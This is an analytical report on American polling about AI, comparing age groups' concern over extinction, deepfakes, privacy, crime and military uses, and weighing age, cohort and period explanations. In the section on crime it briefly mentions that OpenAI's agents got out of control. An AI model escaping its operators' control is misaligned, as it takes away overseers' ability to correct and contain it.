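In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. Among those under 30, 60% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults nearly the same question and had also found older people less concerned. Both polls came soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development.

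YouGov has since repeated the question. The table shows the percentage of each age group who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 60 | – | – | 30 | 46 |
| March 2025 | 27 | 42 | 41 | 35 | 37 |
| March–April 2026 | 43 | 43 | 48 | 44 | 45 |

By March 2025, adults under 30 had become the least concerned group in YouGov's survey. They were 8 points below the oldest adults, which could be due to chance, and 15 points below people aged 30 to 44, which probably is not. A year later, YouGov found all four age groups within 5 points of one another. Concern among the under-30s had risen by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 10. Among all adults, most of the rise had happened by June 2025, when YouGov (2025) put concern at 43%.

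The 2023 question differed slightly from the later ones. YouGov asked about AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, and people who said AI could not possibly end humanity were not asked how concerned they were. In 2025 and 2026, it asked everyone how concerned they were, and asked only about AI. This difference is unlikely to have created the age gap, because the larger April 2023 poll also asked only about AI.

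In 2026, young adults were slightly more likely than the oldest group to be unsure (22% compared with 15%). With unsure respondents excluded, the result still barely differs by age, at 55% and 52%. However, only 8% of under-30s were "not at all concerned", about half the share in each older group.

Two later polls covered the risk itself. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but the magazine gives the full breakdown only to paying subscribers. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of adults saw a high risk, but that figure covers all ages. YouGov's spring survey is therefore the most recent public evidence on how this worry varies with age.

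### What "concerned about the possibility" measures

YouGov's question combines how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone who puts it at 30% may be only somewhat concerned because they feel there is nothing they can do. Ranking these two people by concern would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by how likely they think extinction is.

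How likely people think extinction is and how much it concerns them can differ. In the April 2023 poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers presumably expect such an event without dreading it.

Naming a cause can also raise concern. In the same poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, and 46% about AI causing it. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because AI is only one of the ways humanity could end. YouGov attributes the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

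Concern about AI is also a poor predictor of whether voters prioritize it. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's survey ranked AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. About 2% did both. Roughly a third of those who ranked AI highly thought extinction likely, which is not much more than the share among all voters, though rounding makes the estimate imprecise. Since most of those who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, they must have had other reasons.

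In 2023, young and old people disagreed more about how much to worry about human extinction than about whether it would eventually happen. Under-30s were 33 points more likely than the oldest adults to be concerned about extinction from any cause (62% against 29%), but only 17 points more likely to think it would probably happen within a decade (30% against 13%). YouGov found smaller age gaps when it asked about longer periods.

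### Why young adults were more worried in 2023

Young people have more years to lose, which would explain why age made more difference to how concerned people were about extinction than to how likely they thought it was. A 22-year-old who hears that AI might end humanity by 2060 could expect to be alive then, unlike a 75-year-old. But a nuclear war would also take more years from the young, and in 2023 YouGov found no age difference in concern about nuclear weapons or world war. Young people were also the least concerned group in 2025, when they had almost as many years ahead of them as in 2023.

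Another possibility is that young people had heard more about the danger. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the AI users were not simply more anxious in general. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* also reports that in a YouGov survey in late 2024, 49% of adults who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults.

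The link between knowledge of AI and concern is too weak to explain a 30-point gap. In August 2025, 34% of under-30s told YouGov they understood "a great deal" about what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over and 16% of all adults. If 16% of adults would also have said this in late 2024, that group was about 15 points more concerned than everyone else. The 29-point difference in knowledge between young and old would then make the young only about 4 points more concerned (0.29 × 15).

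Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the 2025 results either. In March 2025, half of under-30s used AI at least weekly, compared with about 9% of the oldest adults, yet the young were no more concerned about extinction. Using AI may even make people less likely to see it as a threat to humanity, as it did in the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues.

People can use AI without having heard the argument that it could cause human extinction, and YouGov did not ask whether they had heard it. It did ask about a common premise of that argument, that AI will become more intelligent than people. In spring 2026, about the same share of under-30s (51%) and the oldest adults (49%) thought this had already happened or was at least somewhat likely.

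A general fear of catastrophe is the explanation that best fits the 2023 figures. The age gap in concern about AI (60% against 30%) was almost the same as the gap for extinction from any cause (62% against 29%). YouGov found similar gaps for climate change, asteroid impact and alien invasion.

Nuclear weapons and world war are the exceptions. Suppose some young adults worried about every possible catastrophe and the rest worried as much as older people did. To raise concern about AI from 30% to 60%, about 43% of young adults would have to worry about everything, since 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.30 ≈ 0.60. Concern about nuclear weapons was 66% overall. If it was also 66% among older people, it would be about 81% among young adults. It was lower than that, so young adults' extra worry must have been about some dangers in particular.

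YouGov's August 2025 survey found a similar pattern. It asked people to choose up to three causes they thought were most likely to make humanity extinct. The table shows the percentage who chose each of the five most common answers.

| Cause | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 61 | 54 | 50 | 56 |
| Climate change | 49 | 40 | 25 | 26 |
| A pandemic | 20 | 29 | 24 | 31 |
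| A meteor or asteroid | 13 | 23 | 25 | 24 |
| Robots or AI | 21 | 18 | 15 | 11 |

Young and old respondents both chose about two causes on average, but young people more often chose climate change and AI, while older people more often chose pandemics and asteroids. The 10-point difference on AI is slightly larger than chance would normally produce. It is compatible with concern being flat across age groups, because respondents were only comparing causes with one another. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely can still name AI as one of the likelier causes.

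Some young respondents may not have been serious. In the same survey, 6% of under-30s and none of the oldest adults chose a zombie apocalypse. YouGov's respondents are volunteers, and careless or joking answers would make fear of unusual dangers look more common than it is. This could explain part of the gap in 2023.

### Crime, hacking and fraud

YouGov also asks about specific ways AI could do harm. The table shows the percentages who were very concerned about six of them.

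| Possible result of AI | 18–29, 2025 | 65 and over, 2025 | 18–29, 2026 | 65 and over, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 50 | 70 | 58 | 73 |
| Political propaganda | 37 | 71 | 48 | 64 |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 39 | 63 | 46 | 60 |
| More powerful surveillance states | 35 | 58 | 34 | 57 |
| Harmful weapons | 33 | 48 | 37 | 51 |
| Criminal activities | 27 | 51 | 35 | 48 |

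In both years, older adults were more likely than young adults to be very concerned about each of the six items. The average gap shrank from 23 points to 16, mainly because young adults became more concerned. In 2026 YouGov showed each respondent only ten of its fifteen items, so the margin of error on each gap that year is about 13 or 14 points. The direction of the gap is much more certain than any single 2026 figure because it appeared in both surveys.

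"The facilitation of criminal activities" is the closest of these items to hacking and fraud, though respondents could also have thought of drug dealing or terrorism. In 2026 older adults were 13 points more likely to be very concerned about it, but the shares who were at least somewhat concerned were almost the same, at 66% of the youngest and 68% of the oldest. Age seems to affect how strongly people worry about AI-assisted crime more than whether they worry at all.

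A separate question about fraud might show a wider gap between young and old. A retired woman with savings has more to lose than a student with none, and she may be thinking of a caller who imitates her grandson's voice. Opinion about hacking may also have changed since the spring, after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had got out of control.

### False information

Young adults are more pessimistic about AI's effect on the accuracy of news, but older adults are more often very concerned about fakes. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 63% of under-30s expected AI to harm the accuracy of news and information online, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over. Among under-30s, 39% expected a very negative effect, compared with 17% of the older group. Older people were more often unsure, but excluding unsure respondents only reduces the 20-point gap in expected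 harm to about 16 points.

YouGov found the opposite for political propaganda and deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a February survey, which asked 1,741 voters to say in their own words how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. Fears about deepfakes and false information came up in every group, but particularly among older voters and women.

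Older people may fear deepfakes more because they doubt they could spot one. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about this and whether people had ever shared a video they later learned was made by AI.

| Generation | Confident of spotting a fake (%) | Have shared an AI video unknowingly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 76 | 38 |
| Millennials | 70 | 35 |
| Gen X | 55 | 25 |
| Baby Boomers | 35 | 18 |
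| Silent Generation | 21 | 12 |

The generations most confident that they could spot fakes were also the most likely to have been fooled. In Gen Z, 76% were confident and 38% had been fooled, so at least 14% were both. However, young people probably share more videos overall, and Quinnipiac could only count people who had discovered their mistake. An 80-year-old who shared several fakes without finding out would have answered "no".

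Young people in Annenberg's survey were confident that they could spot deception, but they expected the news to get worse. This may be because they think other people are easily deceived.

Age makes little difference to what people want done about AI-made images and audio in political advertisements. In Quinnipiac's poll, 90% of Gen Z and 86% of Baby Boomers wanted the federal government to ban them or require disclosure. The figure was lower in the Silent Generation (61%), partly because 21% of them had no opinion.

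### Privacy and children's safety

The Annenberg and YouGov surveys differ on which age group worries more about privacy. In Annenberg's survey, 72% of the youngest adults and 64% of the oldest expected AI to harm privacy, a gap that could be due to chance. But 55% of the youngest expected a very negative effect, compared with 36% of the oldest, and that gap is too large to be due to chance. In YouGov's spring survey, the oldest adults were 14 points more likely than the youngest to be very concerned about privacy.

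This may be partly because Annenberg asked people what they expected to happen, while YouGov asked how they felt. The oldest Americans more readily say they are concerned about AI in general than predict that it will cause harm.

How each survey chose its respondents probably matters as well. When YouGov asked how AI would affect society, equal shares of its youngest and oldest respondents expected a negative effect (44% each). On Annenberg's similar question about the country, there was a 17-point gap, with the young more negative. YouGov's young volunteers therefore seem to be less gloomy than young people chosen at random, or its older volunteers gloomier than older people chosen at random. A difference of that size could account for most of the 22-point difference between the two surveys on privacy. Annenberg's flat result on privacy deserves more weight because its sample was random,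 but it does not show that older people feel less strongly about privacy.

In Annenberg's summer survey, most people in every age group expected AI to harm children's safety online: 66% of under-30s, 60% of those aged 30 to 49, 63% of those aged 50 to 64 and 57% of the oldest. The 9-point gap between youngest and oldest is within the margin of error, and it shrinks to about 6 points when unsure respondents are excluded. Young adults were again more likely to expect a very negative effect (49% against 33%).

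The 30-to-49 group, which includes many parents of school-age children, did not stand out. Being a parent may make little difference, but Annenberg does not report parents separately, so their fears may be hidden among the answers of people without children. Many under-30s grew up with social media, which may be why so many of them are pessimistic.

### Military targeting and surveillance

Age groups differ most over military use of AI. Quinnipiac asked whether people supported or opposed the military using AI to select targets, and using it for security surveillance.

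| Generation | Targets: support (%) | Targets: oppose (%) | Surveillance: support (%) | Surveillance: oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 24 | 69 | 36 | 58 |
| Millennials | 27 | 60 | 44 | 49 |
| Gen X | 42 | 47 | 49 | 37 |
| Baby Boomers | 49 | 40 | 53 | 36 |
| Silent Generation | 47 | 32 | 48 | 29 |

Opposition to AI target selection falls with each older generation, from 69% of Gen Z to 32% of the Silent Generation. Support rises less steeply because about a fifth of the Silent Generation had no opinion on either question.

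Party loyalty explains only part of the age gap. 72% of Democrats opposed AI target selection, compared with 27% of Republicans, a difference of 45 points. Gen Z was 29 points more likely than Baby Boomers to oppose it. For party alone to produce that age gap, the share of Democrats would have to be about 64 points higher in Gen Z than among Boomers, and the share of Republicans about 64 points lower.

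Young people's objection may be to the military as much as to AI. In spring 2026, YouGov asked whether people trusted US military leaders or the military's AI systems more to make decisions about deadly force. Among the oldest adults, 65% chose military leaders, compared with only 40% of under-30s. Few people of any age chose the AI systems (5% of the youngest and 1% of the oldest), but 21% of under-30s trusted both equally, compared with 12% of the oldest. Some who answered "both equally" could have meant that they trusted neither. Older people who trust military leaders may also trust them to decide when to use AI.

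Answers to questions about AI surveillance depend on who is using it and why. Quinnipiac found that Gen Z was the generation most opposed to military surveillance with AI, but YouGov found that under-30s were the least likely to be very concerned that AI would make "surveillance states" more powerful (34%, compared with 57% of the oldest group). Quinnipiac described surveillance by the American military for security, which may sound protective to people who trust the military. YouGov's phrase may suggest a foreign dictatorship or a government that spies on its own citizens.

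### The age slope for each issue

In the table below, "steep" means that the youngest group was more worried or more opposed than the oldest, by more than chance would explain. "Reversed" means that the oldest group was more worried, and "flat" means that the gap could be due to chance. For YouGov's questions about misuse, the figures are from 2026, but the labels are also based on the 2025 survey.

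| Issue | Measure | Source | Youngest (%) | Oldest (%) | Age slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned | YouGov | 60 | 30 | Steep |
| Extinction, 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned | YouGov | 27 | 35 | Flat |
| Extinction, 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | YouGov | 43 | 44 | Flat |
| Extinction, 2025 | AI among the likeliest causes | YouGov | 21 | 11 | Steep |
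| Crime, including hacking and fraud | Very concerned | YouGov | 35 | 48 | Reversed |
| Accuracy of news | Expect harm | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 63 | 43 | Steep |
| Deepfakes | Very concerned | YouGov | 58 | 73 | Reversed |
| Political propaganda | Very concerned | YouGov | 48 | 64 | Reversed |
| Privacy | Expect harm | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 72 | 64 | Flat |
| Privacy | Very concerned | YouGov | 46 | 60 | Reversed |
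| Children's safety online | Expect harm | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 66 | 57 | Flat |
| Military target selection | Oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll | 69 | 32 | Steep |
| Military surveillance | Oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll | 58 | 29 | Steep |
| Surveillance states | Very concerned | YouGov | 34 | 57 | Reversed |
| Harmful weapons | Very concerned | YouGov | 37 | 51 | Reversed |

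## Whether ageing, birth cohort or recent events explain the differences

The age gap in concern about AI closed mainly because recent events affected young Americans more than older ones. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points in less than two years, which is too fast for ageing or new birth cohorts to be the main cause. But events can have a lasting effect on people who were young at the time, so today's young adults may still turn out to be a distinctive cohort.

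### What each explanation predicts for 2046

A life-cycle effect is a difference due to people's age or stage of life, so it changes as they grow older. A cohort effect is a lasting difference due to when people were born and what they lived through while young. A period effect is a change due to events at a particular time, which may affect people of all ages or some ages more than others.

*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) treats age, period and cohort as labels for causes that researchers often have not measured. Age might stand for marriage and children, period for the unemployment rate, and cohort for how much schooling people received. Similarly, 25-year-olds might fear AI because they are looking for a first job, not because of their age itself.

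The three explanations lead to different predictions about how people's views will change as they grow older. Gottfried and colleagues reported that in February 2026, 48% of adults under 30 and 39% of those aged 30 to 49 expected AI to do society more harm than good. People who are 25 now will be 45 in 2046. The table shows what share of them would then expect more harm than good if only one of the three affected their views.

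| Effect | Today's 25-year-olds in 2046 | People who are 25 in 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle | About 39%, like people in their thirties and forties now | About 48% |
| Cohort | Still about 48% | Depends on what they live through while young |
| Period | Depends on events before 2046 | Depends on the same events |

A period effect that was equally strong at every age would not produce a gap between age groups. Recent events can therefore explain the 9-point gap in the February survey only if they affected young people more.

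### Why arithmetic cannot separate the three effects

A person's birth year and the year of the survey determine their age to within a year. Researchers therefore can't compare people of different ages who share both a birth year and a survey year.

Suppose that concern changes by α points with each year of age, by π points with each calendar year, and by γ points with each later year of birth. Then for any number k:

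(α + k) × age + (π − k) × survey year + (γ + k) × birth year = α × age + π × survey year + γ × birth year

The extra terms on the left add up to k × (age + birth year − survey year), which is always zero. An analyst can therefore add any number k to both the age and cohort slopes, subtract k from the period slope, and fit the survey results equally well.

For example, in August 2024 the oldest adults were 20 points more concerned than the youngest. The two groups are about 50 years apart, so concern was about 0.4 points higher for each extra year of age. This could mean that people become 0.4 points more concerned with each year they age. It could also mean that ageing has no effect, that people are 0.4 points less concerned for each year later they were born, and that concern across the country rises by 0.4 points every year. No survey could show which explanation is right.

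Both analysts would forecast that today's 25-year-olds will be 8 points more concerned by 2046. Their forecasts would differ only if the national trend stopped, because people would still grow older.

Surveying the same people repeatedly doesn't separate the effects of ageing from those of recent events, because people grow older as events unfold. Fosse and Winship show that following one cohort measures the sum of the age and period slopes (α + π), while a single survey measures the age slope minus the cohort slope (α − γ).

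The problem affects only steady trends, and concern about AI has changed suddenly. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, it rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group in Pew Research Center's series. People aged by only eight months in that time, and few entered or left each group, so events must have caused the rise.

### The assumptions analysts use

Survey results alone cannot separate steady trends due to ageing, birth cohort and recent events, so analysts have to add an assumption. Many leave out one of the three effects. Others assume that two neighbouring groups, such as people aged 5 to 9 and those aged 10 to 14, have the same age effect. This seemingly minor assumption determines the slopes of all three trends, and a small error in it can greatly distort the results.

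Some statistical packages make the choice automatically. Fosse and Winship show that one popular method, the hierarchical age-period-cohort model, tends to set the cohort slope close to zero. A researcher who used it to study attitudes to AI might report that birth cohort makes no steady difference only because the method assumes this.

Fosse and Winship prefer two other approaches, one of which is to measure the causes themselves. Winship and Harding did this for political alienation in 2008, using measures such as unemployment, education and church attendance, and concluded that period effects mattered most. To do the same for attitudes to AI, researchers would need to know, for example, whether people were looking for work and how much they used social media as teenagers.

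The other approach is to set limits on the slopes for age (α), period (π) and birth cohort (γ). Between November 2021 and August 2024, concern among all adults rose from 37% to 51%, or about 5 points a year, so π + γ was about 5. Over the same months, the gap between the youngest and oldest adults averaged about 0.3 points per year of age, so α − γ was about 0.3. If ageing does not make people less concerned and being born later does not make them more concerned, α must be between 0 and 0.3, γ between −0.3 and 0, and π between 5.0 and 5.3.

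On these assumptions, nearly all of the national rise up to 2024 was a period effect. Without a period effect, each year of ageing would have to make people about 5 points more concerned. A cohort would then go from no concern to unanimous concern in about 20 years.

These limits apply to the national trend, not to the closing of the age gap. Any explanation of why the gap closed has to account for a change among young people that did not happen among older people.

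### The life-cycle argument

The life-cycle argument has three premises, which concern career stage, years ahead and caution.

The first is that AI threatens people starting a career more than those already established in one. Zach Hrynowski of Gallup told Axios that someone in mid-career may be trying out AI without feeling as threatened by it as Gen Z does. In The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), he suggests that students near the end of a degree may be wondering whether they paid to train for a job AI will take. The article also cites a Gallup study in which 42% of bachelor's students had reconsidered their main subject because of AI.

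Hiring records for young people in occupations exposed to AI also support this premise, although workers aged 30 to 49 are more likely than younger workers to fear losing their current jobs.

The second premise is that young people have more years in which AI could affect them, but those years could bring benefits as well as harm. It also does not explain the sharp fall in young adults' concern about extinction between 2023 and 2025.

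The third premise is that people grow more cautious as they age. It fits the American surveys up to 2024 and the pattern in the median country in 2026, but it predicts that older people will be more worried, while the first two predict the opposite. Someone who accepts all three premises can explain almost any age pattern after the fact by deciding which effect was strongest. To make the argument testable, researchers would have to measure the strength of each effect.

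The main objection to ageing as the explanation is that the age gap in concern changed within five years. The oldest adults were 12 points more concerned than the youngest in 2021, 20 points more in 2024 and 4 points more in 2026. If age had a fixed effect on concern, the gap should have stayed about the same.

Supporters of the life-cycle argument could reply that career stage only began to matter when AI seemed able to do new graduates' work. That is plausible, but it makes AI's new abilities part of the cause. Career stage would then explain why an event affected young people more, which is a period effect that varies with age. This explanation would still imply that today's young adults will worry less once they have secure careers.

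### The cohort argument

The cohort argument is based on the idea that people form lasting attitudes while young. Fosse and Winship credit this idea to the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who argued in the 1920s that each cohort acquires values and beliefs that its members keep for life. Society can therefore change as cohorts replace one another, even if no individual changes their mind.

One version of this idea, the impressionable-years hypothesis, holds that people's attitudes change easily in late adolescence and early adulthood and much less easily afterwards. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin tested it against the idea that people become gradually more resistant to change throughout life. They used American election studies from 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1980 that had questioned the same people more than once, and the results favoured the impressionable-years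 hypothesis. Later researchers also found that young adults were much easier to persuade than middle-aged people, but that people became easier to persuade again in old age.

Young people's attitudes might change more because they have more new experiences, or because they give more weight to the same experience. *Opening "Openness to Change"* separates these explanations using the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, which adults of all ages learned about at the same time. The scandal affected young adults more, even with exposure held constant.

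Gen Z would also need to have had an experience that made them distrust AI. Hrynowski suggested to The 74 that the experience was social media. Many of the young people Gallup surveyed came of age when Vivek Murthy, then US surgeon general, was calling for warnings about its use. The article also reports that, the month before it appeared, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman's mental health. Someone who believes that social media companies harmed her as a teenager may well expect AI companies to harm her too.

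The timing does not fit, however. Adults under 30 in 2021 and 2022 had also grown up with social media, yet they were the least concerned age group. Under-30s were still the least concerned in August 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, which counts against the idea that their distrust emerged once chatbots became popular. The warnings and court cases are more recent, but people of all ages heard about them, and parents and grandparents may have taken them as seriously as teenagers did.

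Gallup's surveys of Gen Z are a more direct test, because both covered the same birth years. The share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year. A fixed cohort effect cannot explain a change within the same cohort. Ageing cannot explain it either, because if each year of age lowered the share by 14 points, it would go from 36% to zero in less than three years.

Young people in most other countries also grew up with social media, but between 2025 and 2026 concern about AI measurably rose among under-35s in only five of the 24 countries Pew could compare. Supporters of the cohort argument would need to explain why young people in Sweden became so much more worried while those in France did not.

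Social media could still be relevant, because people who distrust it may have reacted more strongly to bad news about AI. A pollster could test this by repeatedly asking the same young people about both and checking whether those who distrusted social media later became more worried about AI.

### How much new members of the age group can explain

Concern among under-30s could have risen without anyone changing their mind if the people who turned 18 were more concerned than those who turned 30. The rise due to such replacement is:

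Rise = share of the group replaced × (concern among entrants − concern among leavers)

The 18-to-29 group covers 12 years of age, so about a sixth of its members change every two years. If replacement alone caused the 16-point rise between 2024 and 2026, the share who are more concerned than excited would have to be 96 points higher among people entering the group than among those leaving it (16 ÷ 1/6). That would require nearly all the entrants and hardly any of the leavers to be more concerned than excited.

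The real requirement is even higher, because the surveys were only about 22 months apart. The table gives the result for several periods.

| Period | Rise among under-30s (points) | Group replaced (%) | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to June 2026 | 24 | 38.7 | 62 |
| December 2022 to summer 2023 | 13 | 5.3 | About 250 |
| August 2024 to June 2025 | 8 | 6.9 | 116 |
| June 2025 to June 2026 | 8 | 8.6 | 93 |
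| August 2024 to June 2026 | 16 | 15.5 | 103 |

A difference of more than 100 points is impossible. Over the full period since 2021, replacement would need a difference of only 62 points, so comparing just the first and last surveys makes replacement look more plausible than it is.

A better estimate assumes that leavers were as concerned in 2024 as people aged 30 to 49 (47%). Even if every entrant were mainly concerned, replacement would then have raised the group's concern by only about 8 points (0.155 × 53), half of the rise. If entrants were 20 points more concerned than leavers, already a large difference, replacement would account for about 3 points.

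The entrants may even have been less concerned. Most were still at school in early 2025, when school students in Gallup's survey were much less anxious about AI than Gen Z adults. In 2026, 74% of school students and 83% of Gen Z adults told Gallup that AI designed for speed was likely to make learning harder. Gallup's questions differ from Pew's, and some students probably became more worried after leaving school. But nothing in Gallup's results suggests that an unusually fearful group had just turned 18.

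If people who joined the under-30 group between the surveys were as concerned as those who left it, concern among those who were under 30 in both surveys must have risen by about 19 points (16 ÷ 0.845). This is a net figure, so a larger share may have become more concerned while others became less so.

### Assumptions and sampling error in the calculation

The calculation assumes that there are about the same number of people at each year of age, and that few people under 30 died, emigrated or immigrated between the surveys. Modest errors in these assumptions would make little difference. If a fifth of the group had changed instead of about a sixth, entrants would still have to be 80 points more concerned than leavers.

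It also assumes that Pew Research Center measured the same thing in 2024 and 2026. Pew worded the question the same way both times. It ran its panel surveys entirely online until June 2024, then began interviewing some people by telephone. That change came before the August 2024 survey, so it cannot explain the rise since that survey.

Sampling error is a more serious problem, because Pew published no margin of error for the under-30s in June 2026. If the August 2024 sample was about as precise as Pew's similar-sized sample of February 2026, the margin on the 16-point rise is about 7 points, so the true rise could plausibly be from 9 to 23 points. Even a 9-point rise would require people entering the age group to be nearly 60 points more concerned than those leaving it.

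The two-year rise is much stronger evidence than either yearly rise. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, which implies a margin of error of 6 or 7 points on each 8-point yearly rise.

Pew surveys too few of the entrants to check their answers directly. Its August 2026 survey of 5,166 adults included 252 people born in 2001 or later, with a margin of error of 7.5 points for that group (Pew Research Center, 2026). At the same rate, the smaller June sample would include about 40 people who had turned 18 since August 2024, with a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

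Most of the fall in concern among adults aged 50 to 64, from 56% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, must also have come from people changing their minds. About 12% of the group's members were replaced over those two years as people turned 50 or 65. If those who left were as concerned as the oldest adults in 2024, and those who joined were as concerned as people aged 30 to 49 in 2026, this turnover would have lowered concern by only 1 percentage point.

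### Why events seem to have affected young people more

People under 30 changed their minds between 2024 and 2026, while concern stayed at 59% among those aged 65 and over. A period effect that was stronger among the young fits both results without the timing problems of a fixed age or cohort effect.

The shift also appears in other questions. Between 2024 and 2026, expectations of job losses rose more among under-30s than among the oldest adults. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about AI's effect on patients' health. Young adults' job prospects have little to do with whether AI helps doctors treat patients, so worry about work probably isn't the whole explanation.

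Young people may have reacted more strongly because they are generally easier to influence. This would fit the impressionable-years hypothesis and the Watergate result, but it fits poorly with how concern changed after December 2022. If young people were simply more changeable, their concern should have risen more than older people's by the summer of 2023, but it rose at least as much among older groups. People in their fifties and early sixties then became less concerned, at an age when the hypothesis predicts stable attitudes.

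A more likely explanation is that the events of 2024 to 2026 mattered more to young people. Employers hired fewer of them in occupations exposed to AI, while schools and universities changed their rules on AI use. Older people had already become more concerned by 2023, so young people may also have been reacting late to the same news.

Losing a job to AI explains little of the change. In the Axios and Generation Lab poll, only 3% of people aged 18 to 34 said this had happened to them. Even if all of them became concerned as a result, they would account for only 3 of the 16 points. Another 24% knew someone who had lost a job to AI, so hearing about other people's job losses could have had a much larger effect.

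The surveys do not show which events mattered. They also cannot yet show whether events affected people because they were under 30 or because they were born after about 1996, since in 2026 these are almost the same people. Fosse and Winship warn that age, period and cohort effects become even harder to separate when one varies with another, as happens when events affect young people more strongly. The replacement of older generations by younger ones is too slow to explain the rise, but birth cohort may still have influenced how people reacted.

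### Whether party explains the change

Young adults are more likely than older ones to be Democrats, and Democrats have become more worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46% to 56% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 55% to 49%. Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.

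Suppose that 60% of under-30s are Democrats and 40% are Republicans, and that they changed as much as the rest of their parties. Their concern would have risen by:

0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 6 = 3.6 points

This is less than a quarter of the 16-point rise. Even if every young adult were a Democrat, the predicted rise would be only 10 points. In at least one of the two parties, worry must therefore have risen more among young people than in the party as a whole.

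Political ideology could explain slightly more. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats, fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, and did not change significantly among moderates of either party. If 30% of under-30s were liberal Democrats and 15% were conservative Republicans, concern among under-30s would have risen by about 3 points (0.30 × 18 − 0.15 × 14), but it actually rose by 13.

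Party has a clearer effect on the gap between young and old. Young people are more Democratic, which made them look less worried in 2024, because Democrats were less worried than Republicans. By 2026 Democrats were the more worried party, so the same lean made young people look more worried. If the share of Democrats is 20 points higher among the youngest adults than the oldest, and the share of Republicans 20 points lower, this reversal would have narrowed the gap by about 3 points (0.20 × 9 + 0.20 × 7). The gap narrowed by 16 points, so party may account for about a fifth of the change.

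These estimates may exaggerate the role of party. Young people make up a large part of the Democratic Party, so their growing concern partly explains why concern among Democrats rose. Pew could settle the question by publishing levels of concern by age within each party.

A chance surplus of young Democrats in the June 2026 sample is also an unlikely explanation, because Pew Research Center (2026) weights respondents so that the party mix within each age group matches a separate national survey.

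Party and recent events can also overlap as explanations. Candidates debated AI in the 2026 midterm campaign, and some voters may have adopted the views of politicians they support. The campaign would then have changed those voters' minds, with party determining how they reacted.

### Whether education explains the change

Education is even less likely to explain the rise in concern, because the share of young adults with degrees changes slowly. If concern were 20 points higher among graduates than among other young people, and graduates' share of the age group grew by 3 points in two years, that growth would raise concern across the group by only 0.6 points.

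Education also seems to explain little of the age gap at any one time. When Enock and Margetts compared British adults who were alike in other ways, those with and without degrees were about equally likely to be worried, and an age difference remained. In Harvard's youth poll, graduates were only 7 points more likely than others to expect AI to reduce their opportunities. That would produce a 7-point gap between two age groups only if everyone in one had a degree and nobody in the other did.

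But education may affect how young people experience AI. A student of accounting or graphic design may have more reason to follow news about automation than a plumber of the same age. Pew weights its sample by education within each age group, but does not report concern about AI separately for young graduates and non-graduates.

### Whether the change will last

If the impressionable-years hypothesis is right, some of today's young adults will keep their distrust of AI into middle age, turning a period effect into a cohort effect. In 2046, people in their forties might still be warier of AI than both older and younger people, even if the events that first worried them were long past.

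The same hypothesis also gives a reason to expect further change. If young people's attitudes change easily, good experiences of AI could reverse them before they settle. The youngest members of Pew's under-30 group still have several years ahead in which their attitudes could easily change. Young adults' concern about extinction has moved sharply in both directions since 2023.

Attitudes to AI may also be less durable than the political attitudes that Krosnick and Alwin studied. Voters usually choose between the same parties for decades, but the AI that a 45-year-old uses in 2046 will have little in common with the chatbot she used at 25. She could keep distrusting technology companies and still change her mind about AI.

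Researchers could test these explanations by comparing cohorts at the same ages. Fosse and Winship (2023) describe a similar approach, based on the work of the demographer Norman Ryder, that follows each cohort through life instead of trying to isolate the effects of ageing, birth cohort and events. People born from 1997 to 2008 will be aged 28 to 39 in 2036. If pollsters still ask the same questions then, researchers can compare this cohort's answers with those of people who were 28 to 39 in 2026 and people who are 18 to 29 in 2036. If the cohort is still more worried than both groups, after allowing for changes that affect everyone, the events of the mid-2020s probably had a lasting effect on it.

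## What panel data show about individuals changing their minds

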